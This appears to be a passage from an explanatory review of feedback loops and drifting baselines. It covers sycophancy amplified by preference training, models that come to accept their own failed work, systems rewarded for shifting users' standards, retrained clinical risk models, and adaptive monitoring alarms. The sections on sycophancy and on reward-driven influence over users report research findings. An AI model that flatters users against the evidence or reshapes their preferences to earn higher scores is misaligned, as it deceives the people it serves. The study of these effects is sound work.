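Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, a strong relationship with a rank correlation of −0.81. Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed can only produce failures to learn from. The correlation also depends on comparing runs with different judges; among runs in which the model judged itself, the share of failures was only weakly related to the final score.

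The first night is a better test because every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 shopping runs that used one of the readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and that run never learned anything. This makes it hard to argue that the collapse came first, but seven runs is a small sample, and a larger model with a subtler task might be harmed less by learning from a failed attempt.

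The tasks did not get harder during a run, and the simulated users did not change their habits. The study therefore shows that a system can come to treat its own failures as acceptable work, but it doesn't test whether a system would treat a worsening environment as normal. Kongsilp also wrote the rules for how the simulated users behaved in the shopping runs. Real users might be ruder, which would make the system less likely to accept its failures.

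### Why preference training can favour agreement

Politeness distorts the feedback after a task has failed. Feedback can also favour *sycophancy*, agreeing with users against the evidence. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference training increases sycophancy. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to earn higher predicted rewards without moving too far from a base model.

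Suppose a user's question contains a false belief, and each possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. In the idealised version of this training, an answer with reward r becomes more likely in proportion to e^(βr), where β is the strength of the training. It follows that

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of correcting answers)

If the ratio on the right is above 1, training increases agreement. When training is weak, the condition reduces to a simple gap between average rewards:

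average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers > 0

Strong training can behave differently, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate the average of e^(βr) even if most agreeing answers receive low rewards.

The gap comes from the people who compare the answers, but agreement doesn't always get a higher average reward when they choose it most of the time. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections with a probability of 60 percent, but loses to a tenth, excellent correction 99 percent of the time. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are then about −0.09, so corrections get a slightly higher reward on average.

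Shapira and colleagues tested how common the gap is by having public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in a set. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers earned the higher average reward. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more answers per question, the share of agreeing answers among those they kept rose on these questions and fell on the rest. Preference training would therefore have reduced sycophancy on most of the questions.

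The formula also shows why it matters which model serves as the base. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 30 percent of the time, β is 1, and agreeing answers always earn 0.5 more than correcting ones. One round of training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^0.5, or 1.65, which raises the rate to 41 percent. If the developer repeats the training but always measures distance from the original model, the rate stays at 41 percent. If each round instead starts from the latest release and measures distance from that, the odds grow by another factor of 1.65 every time:

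| Round | Agreement, original model as base | Agreement, latest release as base |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 41% | 54% |
| 3 | 41% | 66% |
| 5 | 41% | 84% |

The latest release is a moving baseline, and no single round adds more than 13 percentage points. The example assumes the reward gap stays the same, but in practice new feedback could widen or close it.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty to subtract from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep the rate at 30 percent. They prove that this is the smallest change to the training result that prevents the rate from rising, but they did not train a model with it. The remedy also requires a program that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only through its tone or omissions.

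### A change in who gives the feedback

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to be an empathetic listener, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the model was not told which ones. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of these validation-seekers from zero to 50 percent across models, then tested each model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in half of the posts.

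The original model told 34 percent of the at-fault writers that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, at 34 to 36 percent. Each additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users raised it by three to four points.

A rise like this could mean that the model could no longer recognise fault, or that it still recognised fault but endorsed people more readily. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues compared the endorsement rates for writers who were at fault and those who were not. Both rates rose, and the model distinguished the two groups at least as well as before, so it still recognised fault but endorsed people more readily. The equivalent in an anomaly detector would be a working sensor with a changed alarm threshold.

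The models became more willing to endorse everybody, including at-fault writers who asked to be told directly if they were in the wrong. The endorsement rate for these writers rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for those who didn't ask. The models' scores on a standard test of sycophancy barely changed, and their scores on a standard test of emotional intelligence showed no pattern related to the share of validation-seekers. When the users' goals were visible during training, the model instead endorsed nearly all of the validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most other people.

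Of these language model experiments, this one comes closest to testing feedback that deteriorates. The results suggest that if the share of validation-seekers among an assistant's users grew each year, each retrained version would be more lenient than the last, and its users would be no less satisfied. But Zhang and colleagues compared separately trained models with different mixes of users, rather than following one model as its users changed.

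An assistant may change who uses it. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback. One model in each pair received 90 percent of its feedback from Democrats and 10 percent from Republicans, and the other received the reverse. The paired models then chose different answers 12 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the type of model, on survey questions that divide the two parties and that neither model had trained on. In an earlier experiment, people's politics predicted which commercial assistant they chose. When the researchers combined both effects in a simulation, the models attracted different audiences, learned from them and diverged further.

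In a small model, fully pooling feedback from the whole population cut the share of differing answers from 31.9 percent with separate feedback to 3.8 percent, although each condition had only one run. Pooling stops an assistant's standard from following its own audience, but it wouldn't help if everybody's standards fell together.

The same sorting could hide a decline in quality. If the users who notice mistakes stop using an assistant, the remaining feedback becomes more positive while its work stays the same or gets worse. Törnberg and colleagues studied politics and did not test this.

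### People get used to an assistant

Individual users also change, even when the assistant stays the same. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*, which included joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in a continuing friendship. Each participant had the same version throughout.

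After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People had tired of the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session, and had got used to the others, whose ratings rose by about 0.19.

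The cold versions' ratings rose by nearly four points in a month, which is what a moving baseline would produce. A developer who looked only at those ratings might conclude that the models had improved when they hadn't. The participants may have lowered their expectations, or they may have learned how to get more out of a plain assistant, and the ratings alone can't show which. Habituation doesn't affect every judgment. Helpfulness ratings did not differ overall between warm and cold versions, and that comparison stayed stable over the month.

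Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour later. Waiting for later reactions does not fully solve the problem, because liking and attachment moved in different directions. Over the month, participants became sadder about ending their conversations, and more so with the warm versions, even as those versions became less engaging. A developer who counted return visits might reach the opposite conclusion from one who asked for ratings. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve participants' mental or social health.

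### When low standards earn a higher score

If users' standards can change, a system that aims for high scores may do better when those standards are low. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. A *Markov decision process* describes a system that takes actions, moves between states of the world and collects a reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process adds θ, the user's current state of mind, which determines how the user scores things. Each action can change both the world and θ, so the same action can earn different rewards at different times.

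In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one +100. A system that maximises Bob's total score over three or more steps will therefore convert him.

In an invented example with the same structure, a user's standards fall. An assistant writes a weekly report, either carefully or quickly, and the user scores it. When the user checks the sources, a careful report gets 6 points and a quick one gets 2. When the user doesn't check, a quick report gets 9 and a careful one gets 4, because the careful one arrives later and is harder to read. The user checks a report only if the previous one was careful.

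Over ten weeks with a user who checks at first, careful reports score 60 points. Quick ones score 2 in the first week and 9 in each of the following nine, or 83 in total. The quick strategy's running total is higher from the third week. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause an irreversible change of mind if the best long-run average score after the change is higher than the best one without it.

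A short planning horizon offers protection in the first week, when a system that looks only one week ahead writes a careful report because it earns 6 points and a quick one earns 2. If the user has already stopped checking for some other reason, such as a busier job, a quick report earns 9 points and a careful one 4. Even a system with no foresight then has no incentive to reverse the decline in standards, which it did not cause. It writes the quick report, and the user never starts checking again.

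### Whose standards should count

The scores above apply whatever standard the user has each week. Carroll and colleagues compare this with seven alternatives, including the standards a person had at the start or has at the end. In the invented example, the ten-week totals are:

| Standards that count | User checks at first | User has already stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | Careful 60, quick 20 | Careful 40, quick 90 |
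| Those in each week | Careful 60, quick 83 | Careful 58, quick 90 |
| Those at the end | Careful 60, quick 90 | Careful 60, quick 90 |

Only the starting standards favour careful reports, and only if the user was checking when those standards were set. As with a bearing, a fixed reference helps if somebody set it while conditions were good.

The main objection to *initial* standards is that people may rightly change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's values at the start, when the client still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. Asking the client again later might not help, because the chatbot's encouragement may have kept their answers the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that systems tied closely to users' past preferences will fit a changing social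 environment less and less well.

Judging a result by a person's *current* standards respects the person who has to live with it, but rewards a system for making that person easier to please. There is a good argument for using their *later* standards, since people often judge better in hindsight, but the system can shape those standards too. Carroll and colleagues regard ordinary preference training for language models as close to judging by later standards, because people score an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

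Another option is to use the standards that people would have developed without the system. These allow for ordinary changes of mind, and a randomised group that doesn't use the assistant could help estimate them. But they would rule out credit for a tutor or therapist whose purpose is to change how somebody thinks.

*Informed* standards are those a person would have with better information or more time to reflect. If the user in the example stopped checking because they wrongly believed the quick reports were accurate, an informed user would still want careful ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed standards as a partial solution when preferences change through learning. They argue that the approach fails when people's values change or when people adapt their wishes to poor conditions, because then neither the old preferences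 nor the new ones are necessarily better informed. Someone also has to decide what the informed person would want, and the system's designers may supply their own opinion.

Carroll and colleagues try to avoid choosing among a person's possible standards. They propose that a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to have. This rules out many actions. Suppose the user would give a self-written report 6 points by either standard. If the assistant's quick reports score below 6 by the stricter standard and its careful ones score below 6 by the laxer standard, it may not write any. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) instead propose that developers govern how an assistant changes people's preferences, for instance by requiring that people endorse the changes on reflection. They cite evidence that even asking people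 what they prefer helps form the preference, which makes it hard to measure users' standards neutrally.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look for a standard in the role the system fills rather than in the user's preferences. They suggest that the people affected should agree on what a good assistant does, and that developers should train and judge assistants by that agreement. For the report writer, the agreement might require every source to exist and to support the claim attached to it. An auditor could check a sample of reports against this rule even if the user had stopped checking. The audit would also show whether the user had stopped because the quick reports had become reliable, in which case the lower effort would be a legitimate change.

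Some cases have nothing comparable to audit. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She may have given in to a craving or decided that the rule was making her miserable. A good human assistant would probably remind her of what she had said and ask whether she still meant it, and would then have to decide how many times to ask.

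## Simulations of medical prediction models retrained after deployment

A medical prediction model can change the outcomes it later learns from, because doctors act on its warnings. The new data then don't show what would have happened without those warnings. Most of the evidence on this effect comes from mathematical models and simulations.

### Learning from outcomes the model has changed

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will develop a dangerous complication. For one group of patients, the risk without treatment is 40 percent. The model alerts doctors to any predicted risk above 30 percent, and they give these patients a drug that halves the risk, so only 20 percent develop the complication. After a year, the hospital retrains the model on that year's records. The records show symptoms and outcomes but not why so few patients fell ill, so the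 new model predicts a 20 percent risk for this group. It raises no alert, the doctors don't give the drug, and the risk returns to 40 percent.

| Year | Model predicts | Doctors treat | Actual risk, which the next model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model yet | No | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |

The patients, the drug and the disease never change, but each model fits the year its training data came from and makes wrong predictions for the year in which doctors use it. Complications double in year 2, and a hospital that looked only at its records might conclude that its patients had become sicker. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop and notes that such effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

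If the alert threshold were 15 percent, the retrained model's prediction of 20 percent would still trigger an alert, and treatment would continue. But that figure would now be the risk for patients who get the drug, and a doctor who took it as their risk without treatment would underestimate that risk by half.

### When repeated retraining settles

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, work out what happens when a developer keeps replacing a risk score with one trained on the latest data. Let r be the current score for a certain kind of patient, and h(r) the actual risk once doctors have acted on that score. If the developer can estimate risks perfectly, the next score is

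r_new = h(r_old)

A higher score brings more treatment, which lowers the risk, so h slopes downwards and exactly one score equals the risk it produces. Whether the model reaches that score depends on how steep h is at that score. If the slope is −1 or steeper, a one-point rise in the score lowers the actual risk by at least a point. The scores then end up alternating between two values, unless they start at exactly the score that equals its own risk.

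A mild enough response lets them settle. Liley and colleagues prove this for systems in which

√(k₁k₃) + √(k₂k₄) < 1

Here k₁ and k₂ limit how strongly a small change in the score alters, through treatment, a patient's recorded and unrecorded risk factors. k₃ and k₄ limit how strongly the risk depends on those factors. Some systems settle even though they don't meet this condition.

The hospital's alert is an extreme case because treatment switches fully on or off at 30 percent. Suppose doctors instead matched the dose to the score r, so that the actual risk was 0.4 × (1 − r). The slope would be −0.4, and successive models would predict 40, 24, 30.4, 27.8 and 28.9 percent, converging on 28.6. If the drug were strong enough to remove the risk entirely at a score of 40 percent, the slope would be −1, and the predictions would alternate between 40 and 0 percent.

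A model that has settled predicts the risk that remains after doctors have responded to its prediction, which can be a poor guide to who needs treatment. The patients in the example, at 28.6 percent, would rank below someone whose risk is 30 percent with or without the drug, although they have more to gain from it. Liley and colleagues give their own counterexample showing that settling doesn't generally produce the fewest bad outcomes for a given treatment budget.

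Retraining can also make a better method look worse. In one simulation, a crude first model that could predict only two levels of risk had an average error of 12.4 percentage points. Its replacement used a more suitable method and would have had an average error of 5.6 points if nobody had acted on the first model's scores, but because people did, its error was 19.7 points. A hospital that compared the two models' actual errors would probably keep the crude one.

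The analysis of repeated retraining assumes that nothing else changes. Every round brings new patients of the same kind, and each model trains only on the latest round, so the swings must come from the models' own effect. In a real hospital, patients and treatments change for other reasons too, and a developer whose predictions start to fail can't easily separate those changes from the model's effect.

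Scotland's health service faced this problem with SPARRA, a score for the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, which general practitioners can look up for most of the population. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained the fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see the third version's scores. If doctors had followed up high-scoring patients more closely and kept some of them out of hospital, the new version would have learned to underestimate the risk for similar patients. The researchers did not measure how often this happened. They suggested showing doctors the higher of the two versions' scores, which would slightly reduce accuracy.

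In the hospital example, the higher of 40 and 20 percent is 40, so treatment would continue. The old version serves as a fixed reference, with the usual drawback that it would keep predicting a high risk if the risk had fallen for some other reason, such as better housing. The reference may also be contaminated, since Scotland has used SPARRA in some form since 2006 and earlier scores may have influenced the third version's training data.

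One model can also distort the data for another. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated three intensive care scenarios, in which a hospital retrained a model after using it, built a new model after using another, or used two at once. They used 130,000 admissions at two American institutions, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models for kidney injury and death could impair their own performance and each other's. For example, if a kidney warning leads to treatment that also prevents deaths, a mortality model trained on those records will learn to underestimate the risk of death. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of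 Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals track which patients the predictions have affected.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

In these examples a high predicted risk leads to more treatment, but in intensive care a high predicted risk of death can lead to less. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. ECMO takes a lot of resources and often causes complications, so a hospital might reserve it for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival.

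In one hypothetical case, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9 percent survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors therefore withhold ECMO, and the patients die. After retraining on the next five years of records, the model predicts 0 percent. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the new records contain no evidence of this because none of these patients received the treatment.

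The retrained model is better than the old one by the usual measures. It predicts that all of these patients will die, and they do. Its baseline now includes deaths that treatment might have prevented, and this can't be detected from its accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves this more generally.

This kind of loop can hold a model at either of two baselines. Suppose that better equipment has raised these patients' survival with ECMO to 25 percent. At a hospital whose model predicts 9 percent, doctors don't use ECMO, so they never discover the improvement, and the next model predicts 0 percent. At another hospital, the model predicts 11 percent, so doctors use ECMO, the next model predicts 25 percent, and they keep using it. Both models are now stable and accurate, even though they make different predictions for the same kind of patient.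 Outcomes at the two hospitals also don't swing from year to year in a way that would make anyone suspicious.

Retraining also resets the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, a common measure of quality. If the old model predicts 91 deaths among 100 of these patients and all 100 die, there are nine more deaths than predicted. The retrained model predicts 100 deaths, so the same outcome no longer counts as an excess.

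The ratio is hard to interpret even without retraining. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for just over four years. In the last year, readmissions may have been falling below the number the model predicted, which could mean that care had improved or that the model had become less accurate. When hospitals use models to judge quality, Davis and colleagues recommend maintaining the models at the widest relevant scale, so that one hospital's decline still stands out. This wouldn't help if every hospital had stopped giving the same treatment.

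Balcarcel and colleagues' case shows how the loop works but not how often it happens. Doctors can create the same loop without software. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest, whose physician and family agree to withdraw life support because his prognosis is poor. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. *Critically ill metastatic cancer patients returning home after unplanned ICU stay* notes that several studies have reported this circular reasoning, mainly for brain haemorrhage, traumatic brain injury and cardiac arrest.

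*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* provides more reassuring evidence. It reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who had stayed on life support after cardiac arrest despite poor findings. These patients were not a random sample, so the result doesn't settle the matter even for that hospital. But the study does provide outcomes for people who were treated despite a bleak prediction, which the ECMO records lack.

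### How small permitted losses add up

A model can also get worse even with sound data if whoever approves its updates compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose a regulator accepts any update that is at most half a percentage point less accurate than the current version. Twenty updates that each lose the full half point would all pass, but together they would lower accuracy by ten points, because the baseline moves with each approval. Drug researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when developers only have to show that each new drug is not much worse than the last one approved.

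In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting makers of medical AI software agree in advance on how they would change a product, and then release updates without a new review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several rules for approving such updates automatically. The simulated software made a yes-or-no diagnosis. Its *sensitivity* is the share of sick people it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A new version was acceptable if it lost no more than five points on either measure and gained on at least one.

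In one simulation, the developer kept submitting versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, swapping the measures each time. Every two versions therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, although each version on its own looked like a fair trade. In another simulation, the submitted versions improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity at the end.

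| What a new version must be acceptable against | Steady small losses | Gains, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the first version stays in use | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| All approved versions, with error control | 78.0% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version with the last approved one allowed a loss of about seven points in the first simulation. It gave the best result in the second, presumably because the bad versions were worse on both measures, so no gain on one could offset a loss on the other. Comparing with the first version prevented the gradual decline, but once the software had improved, later versions could lose much of that improvement and still match the first version.

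The policies in the last row avoid both problems by requiring a new version to be acceptable against *every* version approved so far. Under the half-point rule, performance would then fall at most half a point below the best approved version, apart from testing errors, which also add up. If each test lets a bad update through 5 percent of the time, a developer who submits a hundred bad updates can expect about five to be approved by chance.

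Feng and colleagues therefore give the whole series of tests a shared error budget. Each set of tests uses part of the budget and returns it after a fixed period. In the simulations, this kept the expected number of bad approvals in any window of fifteen rounds at or below 0.2. A second version of the policy, which also adds to the budget whenever an update proves better than the current benchmark, gave nearly the same results in both columns.

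The stricter policies approve good updates more slowly. When a developer offered large improvements in every round, specificity over the run averaged 75.3 percent under the shared-budget policy, 77.0 percent under the policy of comparing to the last version, and 79.0 percent when every update was approved.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee assumes the versions keep roughly the same ranking over time. Feng and colleagues also simulated versions that alternated in which performed better, as might happen if patients changed with the seasons. Bad updates then looked good when tested. The main error-controlled policy averaged 68.7 percent over the run, compared with 71.1 percent for never updating.

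Even a perfect comparison of the old and new versions would miss a decline that affects both equally. If a new scanner produces blurrier images, both versions may lose ten points, and the new one will still pass. The comparison also depends on knowing which patients were really sick. Feng and colleagues point out that a test for cancer risk may change what patients and doctors do next, making the true answer impossible to measure. The outcomes used to approve an update then have the same problem as those used to train it.

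### Six years of emergency admissions

Never updating a model also has drawbacks, as a study of a hospital in Western Australia shows. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients the hospital would admit, based on the information nurses record on arrival. They then ran the model on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, quarter by quarter, and compared it with copies retrained every quarter or every half-year on all the data so far.

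Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (*AUROC*), which is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who was not admitted. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Never retrained | Retrained half-yearly | Retrained quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
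| Average error in daily beds needed | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

Retraining slightly improved the ranking of patients and cut the error in predicted beds by 40 percent or more. Retraining quarterly was no better than retraining twice a year. The benefit grew with time and was largest in 2022 and 2023. This is good evidence that updating can help, but the frozen model still ranked patients well after six years, and other models may need updating less. Liley, Bohner and colleagues tested a SPARRA-type model on patients up to three years after its training date and found no significant loss of performance, as long as they recalculated each patient's score from fresh records.

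The two measures also diverged in the triage study, where the retrained models' AUROC rose over the six years but so did their bed error. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The hospital saw about 208 emergency patients a day, so if every predicted probability were four percentage points too high, the order would be the same but the model would predict about eight beds too many. Williams and colleagues suggest that recent changes had too little influence because each retraining used all earlier data. The newest quarter made up about a ninth of the training data at the first update and about a thirty-first at the last. The frozen model's worst quarter was early 2022, during the state's first major COVID-19 wave.

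Because the study used past records, no doctor or bed manager saw the predictions, and the model could not change the outcomes it learned from. The results therefore show how well retraining keeps up with outside change without a feedback loop. A hospital that used the forecasts to decide how many beds to open might get different results.

Better predictions of admissions also don't show that the hospital was admitting the right people. The share of patients it admitted fell from 31.8 percent in 2018 to 28.1 percent in 2022, then rose to 32.5 percent in 2023. The fall might reflect milder cases, better care outside the hospital, or the hospital turning away patients who needed a bed because its wards were crowded. In the last case, the retrained model would learn to predict "not admitted" for such patients, and its AUROC could rise as their care got worse. Researchers would have to check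 what happened to the patients who went home to tell which explanation is right.

### Patients whose care the model does not guide

A developer can keep a model's effects out of its training data by setting aside a *hold-out group* of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, and the developer retrains only on the group's outcomes. If the hospital chose the group at random, comparing it with the other patients also shows how much the model helps.

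Suppose the hospital in the first example sees 1,000 of the high-risk patients a year and withholds alerts for a hold-out group of 100. Those 100 don't get the drug, so about 40 of them develop the complication instead of 20. Withholding the alerts therefore causes about 20 extra complications a year. Ordinary retraining leaves all 1,000 patients untreated every other year, which causes 200 extra complications each time, or an average of 100 a year. But a risk estimate from 100 patients is rough. In about one year in forty, it would fall to 30 percent or lower by chance, and the alerts would be switched off for everyone. A larger hold-out group would make that rarer but leave more people without the drug.

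In this example the hospital would do best never to retrain, because the untreated risk stays at 40 percent. A hold-out group is worthwhile only if something besides the model is changing. Suppose nursing on the wards gets worse and the untreated risk rises to 50 percent. Outcomes in the hold-out group reflect the worse nursing but not the drug's effect, so the retrained model predicts the new risk correctly. But this reveals the decline in nursing only if somebody compares the new figure with earlier years.

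Doctors may also apply what they learn from the model to patients in the hold-out group, whose scores are hidden. If they see alerts for some patients, they may start treating similar patients in the hold-out group. If years of bleak predictions have convinced them that ECMO is pointless after a stem-cell transplant, they will still believe that when the score is hidden.

The ethical objection to a hold-out group is that it withholds information from doctors, who should use everything available for the patient at hand. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) take this objection seriously in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. Randomised trials are usually defended on the grounds that experts don't yet know which treatment is better. That defence hardly applies here, because a hospital that has shown its model to be useful knows that patients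 are better off with it, and a hospital whose model doesn't help has no reason to use it. Patients who don't know they are in the group might also reasonably expect their doctor to have the score.

In reply, Chislett and colleagues argue that the alternatives also harm patients. A model that is never updated becomes outdated, and updating it on contaminated outcomes can make it underestimate risk for the people it was built to protect. Held-out patients can still get every treatment, and their doctors can still judge the risk themselves. This argument is stronger when the score is one of many things doctors consider than when it is the main warning. Chislett and colleagues also acknowledge that a benefit to patients overall may not justify withholding scores from individuals without their consent.

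Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them might work poorly for everyone else. Another option is to choose whole hospitals or districts at random to go without alerts. Patients in the same place would then get the same standard of care, and doctors in the chosen places would see no alerts to learn from. But care would depend on where people live, and a few districts may not represent the country.

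The harm a missing score could do varies greatly between models. SPARRA predicts admissions over a year, and general practitioners weigh it alongside much other information, so Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out group could be defensible. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its estimate of hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, because a missed warning could kill someone within hours and such patients are often too ill to give meaningful consent. They hold this view even though an inaccurate update would also be more dangerous there than for SPARRA.

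If a hold-out group is unacceptable, a developer can try to account for treatment directly. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under a stated treatment, ideally using data from randomised trials. In the first example, the developer could work back from the 20 percent risk with treatment to the 40 percent risk without it, given a record of who received the drug and a trial showing that it halves the risk. Without the trial, the developer would have no untreated patients for comparison, because the alert had prompted doctors to treat them all. Chislett and colleagues add that most British healthcare settings don't record which treatments doctors gave in response to a score.

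## Observations of adaptive systems in everyday use

In large online services, legitimate changes arrive faster than people can deal with them. In *Robust and Rapid Adaption for Concept Drift in Software System Anomaly Detection* (2018), Ma, Zhang and colleagues report that performance measures at Sogou, then China's second-largest search engine, went through more than 3,000 lasting shifts a day, or about one every 29 seconds. These measures included page views per server and response time. Operators expected more than 80 percent of the shifts. For example, if engineers spread a service over more servers, each server gets fewer page views although nothing is wrong.

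A detector that doesn't adapt to such shifts soon becomes useless. Ma and colleagues tested seven common detectors on 288 of Sogou's measures over six months. The table shows two of them after expected shifts, one with a fixed threshold and the other with a running average (α = 0.1). StepWise is the researchers' system for adapting detectors.

| Detector | False alarms after upward shifts | Anomalies missed after downward shifts, out of 2,004 |
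|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 52,678 | 2,004 |
| Fixed threshold with StepWise | 1,645 | 661 |
| Running average | 4,805 | 1,622 |
| Running average with StepWise | 233 | 312 |

After the downward shifts, the fixed threshold missed every anomaly. The running average also did badly, because its alarm limits still reflected the noise at the old level.

StepWise leaves the detector unchanged and converts the new readings to the old scale. It also checks whether a software change caused the shift, as was the case for 95 percent of shifts at Sogou, but an operator has the final say on whether the shift was expected. At a minute each, 3,000 decisions a day would take 50 hours. One software change can shift many measures at once, so operators may be able to confirm them in batches, but they are probably very tempted to approve everything.

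These detectors aren't designed for slow decline. If a service lost half its traffic evenly over 30 days, with one reading a minute, the running average's residual would be only 0.012 percent of the original level under the s/α rule. StepWise compares readings over a six-minute window, so it would probably miss the decline too. The count of 3,000 shifts a day is therefore weak evidence of how many measures were slowly getting worse.

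### A commercial alarm with a documented blind spot

Microsoft sells adaptive alarms to customers of its Azure cloud service. Each alarm learns a measure's usual behaviour, including daily and weekly patterns, and sets its limits from the last ten days of data. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* warns that "slow behavior changes probably won't trigger an alert".

Microsoft's *Generally available* (2022) describes a fix for a related problem, in which a long outage could distort the learned limits long after it ended. The software now recognises long outages and leaves them out of its training data, so the limits don't adapt to them "as the new normal". Like TrackShield's rule for leaving out odd frames, this protects the baseline from sudden events but not from slow decline.

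Customers can set a fixed threshold instead, but they have to choose the value themselves. Microsoft recommends adaptive thresholds to customers who don't know what value to choose, and those customers are also the least likely to notice that a learned threshold has moved too far.

### How slow a decline MOSS can miss

The US retailer Target has a monitor, MOSS, that is meant to catch slow declines in its product recommendations. Every four hours, MOSS samples the recommendations and has a language model score their relevance from 1 to 10. It compares each run with the average of the last seven days to find sudden drops. To find gradual ones, it compares the seven-day average with a thirty-day average and warns if the seven-day average is at least 1.0 point lower.

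This check never detects a decline slower than about 0.09 points a day, however long it lasts. During a steady decline, each average trails the current score by half its window, which is 3.5 days for the short average and 15 days for the long one. The gap between them therefore settles at 11.5 days' worth of decline. For that gap to reach the 1.0 point that triggers the check, the score has to fall by 1.0 / 11.5, or about 0.09 points, a day.

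That limit is less strict than it sounds, because 0.09 points a day is 2.6 points a month on a ten-point scale. *MOSS* reports one production run with an average score of 5.54. If the average fell from there by 0.08 points a day, it would reach the lowest possible score in 57 days without triggering the warning.

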